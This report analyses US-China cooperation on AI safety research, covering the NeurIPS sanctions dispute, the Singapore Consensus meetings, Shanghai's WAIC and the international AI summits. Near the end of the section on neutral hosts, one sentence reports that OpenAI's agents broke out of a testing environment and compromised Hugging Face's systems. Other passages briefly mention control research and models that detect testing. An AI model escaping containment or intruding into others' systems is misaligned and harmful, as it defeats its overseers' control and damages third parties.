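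A researcher who never applied to CAST for money thus lost nothing directly, but people took the announcement as a sign of what was politically safe. One Chinese scientist, who had overseen NeurIPS reviews as an area chair, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because others in China might think it "politically incorrect" and their careers could suffer. Another was still undecided in April, partly because his co-authors in different regions and companies had different constraints. Neither would give his name. Much like the foundation's lawyers, Chinese researchers who wanted to avoid trouble were being more cautious than anyone had ordered them to be.

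Others continued to work with the conference. Lijun Wu, a Chinese research scientist who complained publicly about depending on other people's rules, was serving on its organising committee at the time. In the autumn the conference website still listed a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from the Chinese company Ant Group.

### How many researchers stayed away

The size of the boycott is uncertain, partly because people disagree about how much Chinese researchers contributed before it. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* estimates that institutions in mainland China produce 12% to 15% of accepted papers, which would be roughly 630 to 790 of the 2025 total. The Wire China cites an analysis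 by AI World, which maps the AI industry, that found China had overtaken the United States in papers presented in 2025 and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. Both claims can be true only if the two sources count papers differently, since American institutions would otherwise have produced less than 15% as well. *The Economist* estimates that about half of the 2025 papers involved someone with a Chinese academic background, but that includes people who now work in the United States, whom a Chinese boycott would affect much less.

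The only evidence about participation after the dispute is indirect. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 proposals for workshops, the smaller meetings held alongside the main conference, and called this a significant increase on the year before. A general collapse of interest is therefore unlikely, but the total does not show how many of the organisers were Chinese.

Even the number of submissions would be a poor measure. Submissions grew from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, or about 18% a year on average. If that growth continued, the total might not have fallen even if every institution in mainland China had stayed away, assuming their share of submissions was also 12% to 15%. A better test would compare the number of papers from Chinese institutions with the number from similar institutions elsewhere, before and after March 2026. It would also help to know whether Chinese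 submissions rose at conferences that CAST still approved of.

### Joint research after 2019

American and Chinese scientists had become less likely to write papers together in the several years before the NeurIPS dispute. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney examined 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in the Web of Science, a database of academic papers. She told The Wire China that collaboration between the two countries in AI peaked in 2019, and that the share of publications with both Chinese and American authors has been falling. Researchers increasingly cluster around either China or the United States.

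The share of papers that are joint can fall even when their number does not, because China's own output has grown so fast. Authors based in China led 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, twice the figure for 2020. If the two countries' output in a field rose from 10,000 papers to 16,000, and their joint papers from 1,000 to 1,200, the joint share would drop from 10% to 7.5% even though scientists were working together more often. This may be why Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers are still each other's most frequent foreign partners, while Zhang finds them growing more separate.

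American scientists blame visa restrictions and the China Initiative for part of the decline. The first Trump administration launched the initiative to fight economic espionage, but it ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. Ren Mengye of New York University, communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he saw very few collaborations between the two countries, if any, and that colleagues worried even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at an American public university avoided contacts that might attract scrutiny, although all his research was public. He also found it very hard to get applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

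These accounts show how an investigation can deter people who are not under suspicion, but they come from a few scientists who agreed to talk to a reporter. The date of the peak does not identify the cause either, because the pandemic interrupted travel from 2020, the US government was restricting technology exports, and Chinese scientists had more and better-funded colleagues at home. Isolating the effect of the investigations would require comparing American scientists who had Chinese co-authors with otherwise similar scientists whose co-authors were elsewhere.

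There is also evidence against a general exodus. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the study of Chinese views on AI risk, tracked 100 Chinese researchers at American organisations and found that 87 were still in the United States in 2025. This is compatible with the professor's trouble finding applicants, because people with jobs and homes in a country may stay while fewer new students come. The figure also doesn't show whether those who stayed still work with anyone in China. Some may have kept their American jobs but stopped working with Chinese co-authors to avoid scrutiny.

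Government restrictions can hinder safety research even when they don't stop anyone from travelling or publishing. For example, the American limits on Anthropic's Mythos 5 prevented safety researchers abroad from examining the model, even to look for flaws that would have concerned Americans too.

### Why a state might still screen

American officials have reasons to watch scientific contacts with China, among them the nuclear espionage of the 1990s. Some research also has military uses that the scientists did not intend. Sanctions would be weaker if every organisation with a scientific purpose could exempt itself, because a company on a sanctions list could then use a research partner to obtain things it is barred from buying.

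The argument about leaks is fairly weak for a conference. NeurIPS publishes its papers for anyone to read, so if it had refused a paper from Huawei, Huawei's engineers could still have read everyone else's research, while others would have been unable to read Huawei's. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania points out that innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba have changed how other developers build their models, so Western researchers would lose by the separation too.

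A better argument for excluding a listed organisation is that taking part is valuable in itself. Reviewers improve a paper, acceptance brings prestige, and companies use NeurIPS to recruit. A government trying to isolate an organisation might reasonably want to deny it these benefits. This argument fits the SDN list, which is meant to cut its targets off from Americans altogether, but not the military list, for which the US government had chosen only a ban on trading in securities.

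The effects of screening also depend on whether it applies to institutions, countries or topics. The corrected NeurIPS rule applies to institutions, so a Chinese citizen at an unlisted university can submit a paper, but an American who represents an SDN cannot. The Wolf Amendment applies to a country, barring NASA from bilateral work with China. A government could also screen by topic, letting scientists from any institution discuss how to report AI accidents while restricting work on methods that bring out a model's full ability to carry out cyberattacks. For safety research, screening by topic would match the risk more closely, since a harmless-looking partner can still leak a dangerous technique. But somebody would have to judge each project, which takes more expertise than checking a name against a list.

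The original NeurIPS rule also screened by institution, but it still went wrong because the organisers used the wrong lists. A rule that doesn't mention nationality can also affect mostly people of one nationality, as Chinese researchers felt this one did.

### Whether moving would help

Some researchers wanted NeurIPS to leave the United States. Roudi has never been to the conference, partly because applying for an American visa takes Iranians so long. He would be happy to see conferences move to places where they are less likely to exclude people, and Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York agrees. The main 2026 meeting was already due to take place in Sydney, with smaller ones in Paris and Atlanta, so people who could not get an American visa had two other places to go. The organisers assigned 76 of the 102 workshops to Sydney and Paris.

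None of this changed the sanctions problem, because American law applies to the foundation wherever its guests meet. The foundation would have to move abroad to escape that law, as some critics proposed. It would then come under the laws of its new home, which might also include sanctions, and it could still have trouble with American law if it relied on American staff, sponsors or banks. The foundation could more easily give Chinese researchers a say in how it interprets the rules. Its board in 2025 came mainly from institutions in the United States and allied countries, and the public list included nobody from an institution in mainland China. A Chinese board member might have warned the others how people in Beijing would read the handbook, though they could not have changed the sanctions.

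In the weeks after the dispute, CAST approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how they could compete better with foreign ones, according to a scientist who helps to run one of the Chinese conferences. Such a conference would be free of American sanctions law, but its participants would depend on the Chinese state, which also controls who may enter and leave the country. In the same week as the NeurIPS dispute, Reuters noted reports that China had barred two executives of the AI start-up Manus from leaving while regulators reviewed its sale to the American company Meta.

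## Government-hosted research conferences in Singapore and Shanghai

Researchers who can't rely on American conferences and don't want to depend on Chinese ones can meet in a third country. Singapore's government organised such meetings on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026. China's government, which unlike Singapore's is a party to the US-China rivalry, also hosts foreign safety researchers every July at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai.

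### Two meetings in Singapore

The first meeting took place on 26 April 2025, while the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, was in Singapore. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which develops and regulates Singapore's digital industry, organised the meeting with support from the digital ministry. Public money therefore probably paid for at least part of it. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part.

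The participants produced a list of research priorities, published the following month as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). A planning committee of eight academics wrote the first draft, using the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas from developers, governments and universities. Five of the eight worked at North American institutions, two at Tsinghua University and one in Singapore. All the participants then commented on the draft over several rounds, in writing and in person. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing were IMDA officials.

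The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and from the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes. About 15 came from Chinese universities and research organisations. The contributor list includes nobody from a Chinese technology company or a US federal agency.

IMDA's second meeting, in May 2026, drew a similar number of people from 13 countries, and an updated document followed in July. The committee now had 14 members, including five from Chinese institutions and one IMDA official, Lee Wan Sie. IMDA shared the secretariat with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

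Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* alongside people from OpenAI and Meta. Two months earlier, the NeurIPS organisers had briefly barred Huawei's staff. The Singaporean agency that brought the contributors together has less reason to fear American sanctions law than the NeurIPS foundation in California does.

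### What the researchers agreed on

Song and colleagues divide safety research into three areas. *Risk assessment* measures how likely and how severe a harm is. One method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without an AI system. *Development* covers specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification and verifying the result. *Control* means monitoring a system once it is in use and intervening when it misbehaves.

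In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, *societal resilience*, because growing misuse had convinced them that prevention was not enough. This area includes patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also gave more attention to models that can detect when they are being tested, and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed models.

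Both editions identify "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that competitors can share without giving up much of an advantage. For example, developers or countries could warn each other that a new system could help criminals anywhere. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety. Like Bucknall and colleagues, Song and colleagues would share risk thresholds but are wary of sharing methods that draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

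Song and colleagues also describe a way for outsiders to test a model when neither side trusts the other. The testers have no direct access to the model's parameters, so they can't copy it, and they don't tell the developer exactly which tests they run, to keep it from preparing the model for them. The researchers think this is possible, but somebody still has to build it and decide how much access each kind of test needs.

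The idea of areas of mutual interest comes from Bucknall and colleagues, whom both editions cite, and Bucknall contributed to the second edition. The Consensus is therefore not independent evidence that rivals can share these things safely, but it does show that a large group of experts, including Chinese and American ones, was willing to endorse the argument.

### Safety research at a trade fair

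WAIC is far larger than the Singapore meetings and has several purposes. Jamestown's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) traces it to 2018, when Shanghai officials presented it as having national and international ambitions and the approval of several central government bodies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the foreign ministry, four other central departments and the Shanghai government as organisers of the 2026 conference. Officials promised more than 1,400 guests, 140 forums and 300 product launches.

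Much of WAIC was business. Global Times' *WAIC wraps up with $3.01 billion in expected deals* (2026) reports that the expected value of purchases rose about 25% from the previous year. Safety researchers who go are attending a trade fair and a diplomatic event as well as a scientific meeting.

The safety forums are a small part of the programme, and the state does not run all of them. Concordia AI hosted one in 2024 and another in 2025. The 2024 speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Ruimin He, a Singaporean member of a United Nations advisory body on AI. Geoffrey Hinton came to Shanghai in 2025 for the private dialogue on AI safety before WAIC, then spoke at the conference. In an interview reported in Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025), he argued that all countries share an interest in "preventing AI from replacing humans".

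In 2026 Bengio spoke again, at a forum on the safety of frontier systems and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the other speakers included Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, both members of Singapore's steering committee. Lee Wan Sie, the IMDA official on that committee, also spoke at the conference. On 18 July China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes and co-host the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (2026) held a closed-door dialogue on testing advanced models and protecting critical infrastructure.

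Western governments were less visible than Western researchers. The only foreign leaders that *29 quốc gia bắt tay Trung Quốc lập liên minh AI mới* (VietTimes, 2026) names as attending were the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Thailand and Cambodia, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology companies refused to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress who visited that July. The visit coincided with American accusations that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had improperly used Anthropic's models, which gave the companies an obvious reason to be careful.

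### Who chose the subjects

In Singapore, researchers wrote the first draft and so had most of the influence over which subjects it covered. But the state's influence grew between the two meetings, as an IMDA official joined the steering committee. A new companion report to the 2026 document sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure somebody can interrupt it.

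Its contributors explain that companies needed guidance on agents because doubts about reliability were discouraging adoption. Singapore's government shares this concern, and updated its own guidelines on agents in the same week as the meeting. Before the meeting, Teo predicted in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that systems of several agents would be on the agenda, and one of the ten principles concerns them. This doesn't prove that officials picked the subject, because companies everywhere were deploying agents in 2026 and researchers had their own reasons to worry about them.

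In Shanghai, officials control the opening ceremony and the documents released there, while the organisers of a side forum appear to have more say over its speakers and subjects. Shanghai's party secretary announced a declaration on AI governance at the 2024 opening ceremony, and officials announced a governance action plan at the 2025 ceremony. Most of the safety forums met after these announcements, so what foreign scientists said at those forums could not have changed either text. In the private dialogues on AI safety, by contrast, scientists agreed on a statement before meeting officials.

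### Whether participants could disagree

The 2025 Consensus states that its contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers. It also leaves some disagreements unresolved. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts think it implausible that humans could lose control of AI within the next several years, while others think it likely. They treat the disagreement as a reason for more research.

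But several rounds of comments aimed at "broad consensus" can remove a minority's views from a text. The published account of the process mentions no vote and no way to record an objection. The organisers also ruled out AI policy, so the participants never had to agree about who should regulate developers or who should pay for accidents, subjects on which the American and Chinese governments differ. A list of research topics is fairly easy to agree on, because opponents of a topic lose little when it is added and nobody has promised to fund it.

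WAIC speakers had some freedom too. At the 2026 opening ceremony, according to VietTimes, President Xi Jinping called for open-source AI that developing countries could use. Speakers at the safety forum discussed open weights, whose dangers the Singapore contributors had stressed, though this does not show that they criticised Xi's policy. At the conference, Concordia AI also launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of advanced models. In its August update, it reported that the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold, findings that did little to promote the industry exhibiting at WAIC.

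Chinese scientists have the same ties to their government when they meet at a neutral venue. Meeting in Singapore may spare them from speaking in front of Chinese officials, but the 2026 contributors included two people from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.

### What Singapore wants from hosting

Singapore's government is open about its interests. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), the digital minister described safety as "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She said Singapore can't outspend the largest investors in AI, so it wants to attract companies and researchers by being a place where people trust the technology. Two days later, IMDA's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* (2026) announced industry partnerships intended to strengthen the country's position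 as a leading AI hub.

Some of the commercial interests are more specific. On the day of her speech, Teo announced a scheme to accredit companies that test AI systems for paying clients. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists six companies that had shown interest in the scheme, and employees of three of them, AIDX, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan, contributed to the 2026 Consensus. The foundation promotes AI testing, and its executive director, Lee Wan Sie, is a member of the committee that oversaw the Consensus.

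The Consensus calls third-party audits an emerging pillar of risk management, so the host and some contributors stand to gain if its readers agree. This conflict of interest probably did not distort the text much, because outside testing was already a standard recommendation among safety researchers with nothing to sell, including the IDAIS scientists.

The conferences also have diplomatic benefits. Singapore chairs the AI governance working group of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials present the Consensus as a common language that the region's governments could use to coordinate research and regulation. The minister also said that IMDA was working with the UN Development Programme to connect the 2026 meeting with the UN's dialogue on AI.

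Max Tegmark, who served on both committees, saw a political purpose and approved of it. He told Euronews (2025) that a summit in Paris in February 2025 had left the impression that people disagreed about AI safety, and that Singapore's government was "clever to say yes, there is an agreement". A host that wants to show agreement has a reason to avoid divisive subjects, and leaving out policy kept them off the agenda.

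### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has used its conference to build an international institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 WAIC. On 16 July 2026, the day before the 2026 conference opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters.

The Shanghai government's notice, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), describes an independent intergovernmental body that aims, but is not obliged, to promote international cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". The organisation may not have been fully set up when the conference closed, since China's foreign ministry then spoke of major progress in establishing it. According to VietTimes, other countries could still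 join as founders until 30 July.

The WAICO founders that VietTimes names include ten African countries, five from Southeast Asia, four from Central Asia and four from Latin America, as well as Russia and Belarus. No Western power is among them, and neither is Singapore. Speakers at a Brookings policy dialogue a week after the signing thought that WAICO was more about "optics" than clear commitments, and that few African countries had joined, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. VietTimes' list contradicts the second point, as African countries make up about a third of the founders, including Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa.

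WAICO's relationship to the United Nations is also ambiguous. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) calls it an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system, although Beijing has long wanted the UN at the centre. But the agreement invokes the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. Beijing may see no contradiction between supporting the UN and having an organisation in Shanghai over which it has more influence.

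Many of the founders probably care more about access to AI than about catastrophic risks. In the UN's consultation on its AI governance dialogue, governments ranked building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Xi addressed that demand by promising 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. He also called for AI to remain under human control and objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek report that connects the speech with American export controls.

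DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists, introduces the 2026 conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch its own model of global AI development. The conference could still be a real opening for safety researchers. China gains more prestige from a visit by Bengio or Hinton if the visitor speaks freely than if he is visibly reading from a script. The researchers get to address Chinese developers and officials they would otherwise struggle to reach. In return, they lend some of their reputation to an event that the host also uses to promote its diplomacy. A scientist who thinks WAICO is a distraction from safety might reasonably stay at home.

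A country can join WAICO without taking China's side. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI, and in July it became a founder of WAICO.

### Research after the meetings

The Consensus was supposed to increase spending on safety research. A year later, the second edition reported that investment in making AI more capable still outpaced safety efforts. The minister told the contributors that she was "encouraged by offers of funding" for the projects they had prioritised, but she named no donor, amount or project.

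The clearest example of joint research in Singapore is a fellowship run by the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), whose staff contributed to the 2026 Consensus. *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open* offers three months in Singapore from September 2026, with a monthly stipend of 5,000 Singapore dollars and up to 30,000 US dollars of computing power per project. The mentors come from Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan universities, among other places. Fellows must produce joint research, which a conference does not require. The advertisement does not mention the Consensus, so the fellowship might have existed without it. The first fellows will not finish until December.

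It is just as hard to tell which results the Shanghai conference caused. Concordia AI launched its monitoring platform at WAIC but could have launched it elsewhere. The conference's official products included a government action plan for AI cooperation, with security governance as one of eight areas.

Researchers could test whether either conference increased research by comparing spending on the topics its participants recommended with spending on similar topics they left out. New papers by Chinese and Western coauthors who first met at one of the events would also be good evidence. For now, there is a stronger case that the Singapore meetings shaped research agendas, because they produced a research agenda and the Shanghai conference did not.

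### How much a neutral host can do

Singapore avoided some of the problems of meeting in a rival's territory. Chinese companies and American developers contributed to the same document, and neither country's president gave an opening speech. Singapore's commercial interests may also help keep it neutral. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports that Tan Kiat How, a minister of state, compared the AI hub Singapore hopes to become with its position as a financial centre, where companies from all over the world operate with confidence. A country with that business model would lose a great deal if Beijing or Washington decided it favoured the other.

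That incentive could weaken if the United States and China forced Singapore to choose between them. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as an increasingly important focus of both countries' efforts to build AI partnerships. In September 2026 Singapore also joined more than 20 countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of the most advanced models. A developer or government opposed to such controls might not regard that position as neutral.

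Comparing Singapore with Shanghai does not isolate the effect of neutrality, because the Singapore event is a workshop for about 100 people and the Shanghai event is an exhibition with thousands of products. Several of the same people spoke at both, including Bengio, Xue Lan and Lee Wan Sie, which suggests that format matters at least as much as the country. A small technical meeting in Shanghai, whose participants wrote their own conclusions, might have produced something close to the Singapore Consensus. The IDAIS scientists did much the same there in 2025.

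A neutral host also has little power over the developers whose conduct matters most. Teo acknowledged that countries like Singapore may never control the frontier of AI. A Chinese ministry that hears a good proposal in Shanghai can order Chinese companies to adopt it, but Singapore's government has no such authority over companies in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

The 2026 contributors concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Their priorities include confining AI agents to controlled environments so that mistakes stay contained. OpenAI employees contributed to both editions. In July 2026, two months after the second meeting, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled testing environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The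 Consensus contained no promises, so OpenAI had not broken any commitment made in Singapore.

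## The AI summits and the scientific report they commissioned

The Singapore researchers' first draft drew partly on the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park. The report summarises the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. Scientists write it, and governments cannot edit it. Governments have since held three more summits, each ending in a declaration that officials negotiated. Much the same governments backed the summits and the report at the start, so comparing the two gives some idea of how the treatment of a subject differs when officials write the text and when scientists do.

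### Four declarations

| Summit | Who signed | Who did not | Safety in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | Nobody who attended | Most of the text; "safe" or "safety" 15 times |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China, Brazil | Safety alongside innovation and inclusivity, with an annex on safety science |
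| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain | One paragraph of about 70 words; "safe" or "safety" 6 times |
| New Delhi, 18–19 February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had signed at Bletchley | A short section on security; neither word appears |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) deals mainly with the most capable general-purpose models. Its signatories said these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each would make its own policies in response. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, the policy part was coordination rather than collaboration, and phrases such as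 "as appropriate" let each government decide how much to do.

Britain's invitation to China was controversial at home. Liz Truss, a former Conservative prime minister, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, urging him to withdraw it. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that Britain should work on the technology with its allies. Other Conservatives objected too, at a time when the police were investigating a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, attended the summit, and China signed the same text as the United States.

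China's part in the summit was limited, however. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and ten companies endorsed working together on safety testing, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among them. The network of government testing institutes that grew out of the summits has also left China out. Little in the main declaration supports the objectors' fears, since it disclosed no technical information and was more explicit about catastrophic harm than the Paris or New Delhi texts. But it also did not bind China to anything, so Truss could fairly have asked what Britain had gained.

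In Seoul, leaders kept safety as a goal and added innovation and inclusivity. According to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and a larger group of ministers signed a statement the next day. The ministers' examples of severe risks included models that help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons or that evade human oversight. China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but are missing from the list of ministers in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024). Their absence doesn't show whether they objected to the text, and the EU's signature partly covered Ireland.

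France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and shared the chair with India. The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of its signatories, covers access to AI, jobs, energy and market concentration. In the paragraph on safety, the signatories praise Bletchley and Seoul and note the voluntary commitments made there, but they promise further work only on false information and transparency. The Bletchley statement mentions safety more often than the Paris one, and its length, about a third greater, explains only part of the difference.

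Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 signed again in Paris. The Canadian list of signatories omits Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, but the absence of the United States and Britain attracted far more attention. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security. The United States did not publish a detailed objection, but Vice President JD Vance criticized the emphasis on danger, telling the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

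Both countries endorsed the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) a year later. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times, mostly to describe platforms and principles that the signatories merely "take note of" or "recognize". On security they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. There is nothing about catastrophic harm, loss of control or testing before release. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, and a text that all four could accept in February 2026 was unlikely to ask much of anybody. (Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 endorsements where the embassy lists 89, so a few may have come late.)

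Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are AI that brings prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), so safety will return to the agenda, at least in the wording. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will direct the preparations, and the Swiss federal government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on them, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

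### Why the summits turned to investment

The host chooses a summit's name and themes and writes the first draft of its declaration, and this clearly affected how much the declarations said about safety. France and India both signed the Bletchley declaration, and each still had the same leader when it hosted its own summit. But France's declaration cut safety to a paragraph, and India's left it out. France had announced an "action" summit in 2024, before the American election, so Donald Trump's return to the White House can't explain the French agenda. Most of the Bletchley countries also signed the French declaration, which suggests that many governments don't hold strong views about what a summit declaration says.

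Britain's summit was also run by a government, but it focused on safety. The summits differed because their hosts wanted different things. Sunak had made AI safety a personal project and hoped to make Britain the place where governments dealt with it. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to show that Europe could still compete, and used the Paris summit to announce about €109 billion of investment in AI in France. India wanted cheap access to AI for developing countries and money for its own industry. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a boost of $200 billion.

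Companies had commercial interests at every summit. At the first, at Bletchley, ten companies joined the statement on testing, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the presence of business alone does not keep governments from discussing safety. By 2025, however, governments had more to gain by pleasing investors. A minister who wants to announce a data centre at a summit will find it awkward to warn there that AI may be catastrophic.

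Changes of government explain who signed better than they explain what the texts contained. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul. The Trump administration refused in Paris but signed in New Delhi, where India offered a declaration with no hint of regulation. Britain also refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi, but its change of government is a weaker explanation. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, so the new government was not obviously less concerned about safety than the old one. If it refused in Paris because the statement neglected national security, it should also have objected in New Delhi, where the text has even less on the subject. The wish to stay close to Washington may have influenced both decisions, although British officials denied this about the first.

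Four summits are too few to separate these causes cleanly. Most likely, governments changed the subject because they hoped to attract investment, and they were able to because they hosted the summits. The change was easy because a different country runs each summit and no permanent office follows up on earlier promises. The private dialogues among scientists also moved to a new city each time, but they kept the same organiser and many of the same people, and they focused on extreme risks at all five meetings.

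### A report that governments order but do not edit

At Bletchley the governments also agreed to support what was then called a "State of the Science" report. A minister told the UK Parliament that it would summarise the latest research to help countries reach a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and how it might be dangerous. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the report and provided the staff to run it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

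Governments take part by nominating representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel. For the second edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each named one. Representatives comment on drafts and can expect the writers to correct any mistakes they spot, but the writers decide what the report says. More than 100 experts contributed, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts, led by the chair, "collectively had full discretion over the report's content". A government therefore can't remove a finding it dislikes or delay publication by withholding its consent.

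A government that disagrees with the report can object in public or leave. The interim edition had a section for differing views, where Ireland's representative complained that some of the language might make humanity's prospects seem bleak whatever anyone did. Readers could see both the text and the objection. A negotiated declaration doesn't offer this, because negotiators usually settle disagreements with wording that hides them.

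The report also avoids some disputes because of its mandate. It covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well the methods for managing those risks work, but it doesn't recommend policies. Where experts disagree, as they do about whether humans could soon lose control of AI, the report describes the disagreement without taking a side. A government can therefore accept the report as a fair summary of the science without agreeing to do anything.

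Time magazine reported that the United States had declined to back the report's second edition in 2026, after backing the first, and that Bengio had confirmed this. American officials had commented on earlier drafts. Britain, China and the EU were among the backers. The number of nominating countries fell from 30 to 29 between the two editions, which is consistent with the US leaving. It is unclear whether the US government objected to something in the report or was simply withdrawing from international bodies, as it was doing in several other fields at the time.

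Countries backed the report by nominating panel members, which did not mean endorsing each finding. Because the report never had the agreement of all 30 governments on its contents, it lost little when one of them left. The writers published it on schedule, and American researchers and companies could still contribute to it and read it.

The summits, however, made little use of the report. The Paris statement mentions earlier summits, several UN resolutions, an African strategy and a planned UN panel, but not the report that governments had ordered at Bletchley and received less than two weeks before. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention the second edition either. The Singapore researchers did use the report, as did many people who write about AI policy.

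### The climate panel's bargain

Governments have commissioned scientific reports on climate change for much longer than on AI, and they kept control of part of the text of the climate reports. The UN's environment and weather agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it has 195 member governments. The governments nominate scientists, and an elected bureau chooses the authors from among them. The authors write long chapters, which other experts and the governments review.

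Each report also has a Summary for Policymakers. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without arguing over individual lines, but they go through the summary sentence by sentence. Delegates from every member government meet the authors for several days, put each sentence on a screen and discuss it until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. Governments can therefore remove a true statement from the summary or make it vaguer, but they cannot add a false one unless the authors allow it.

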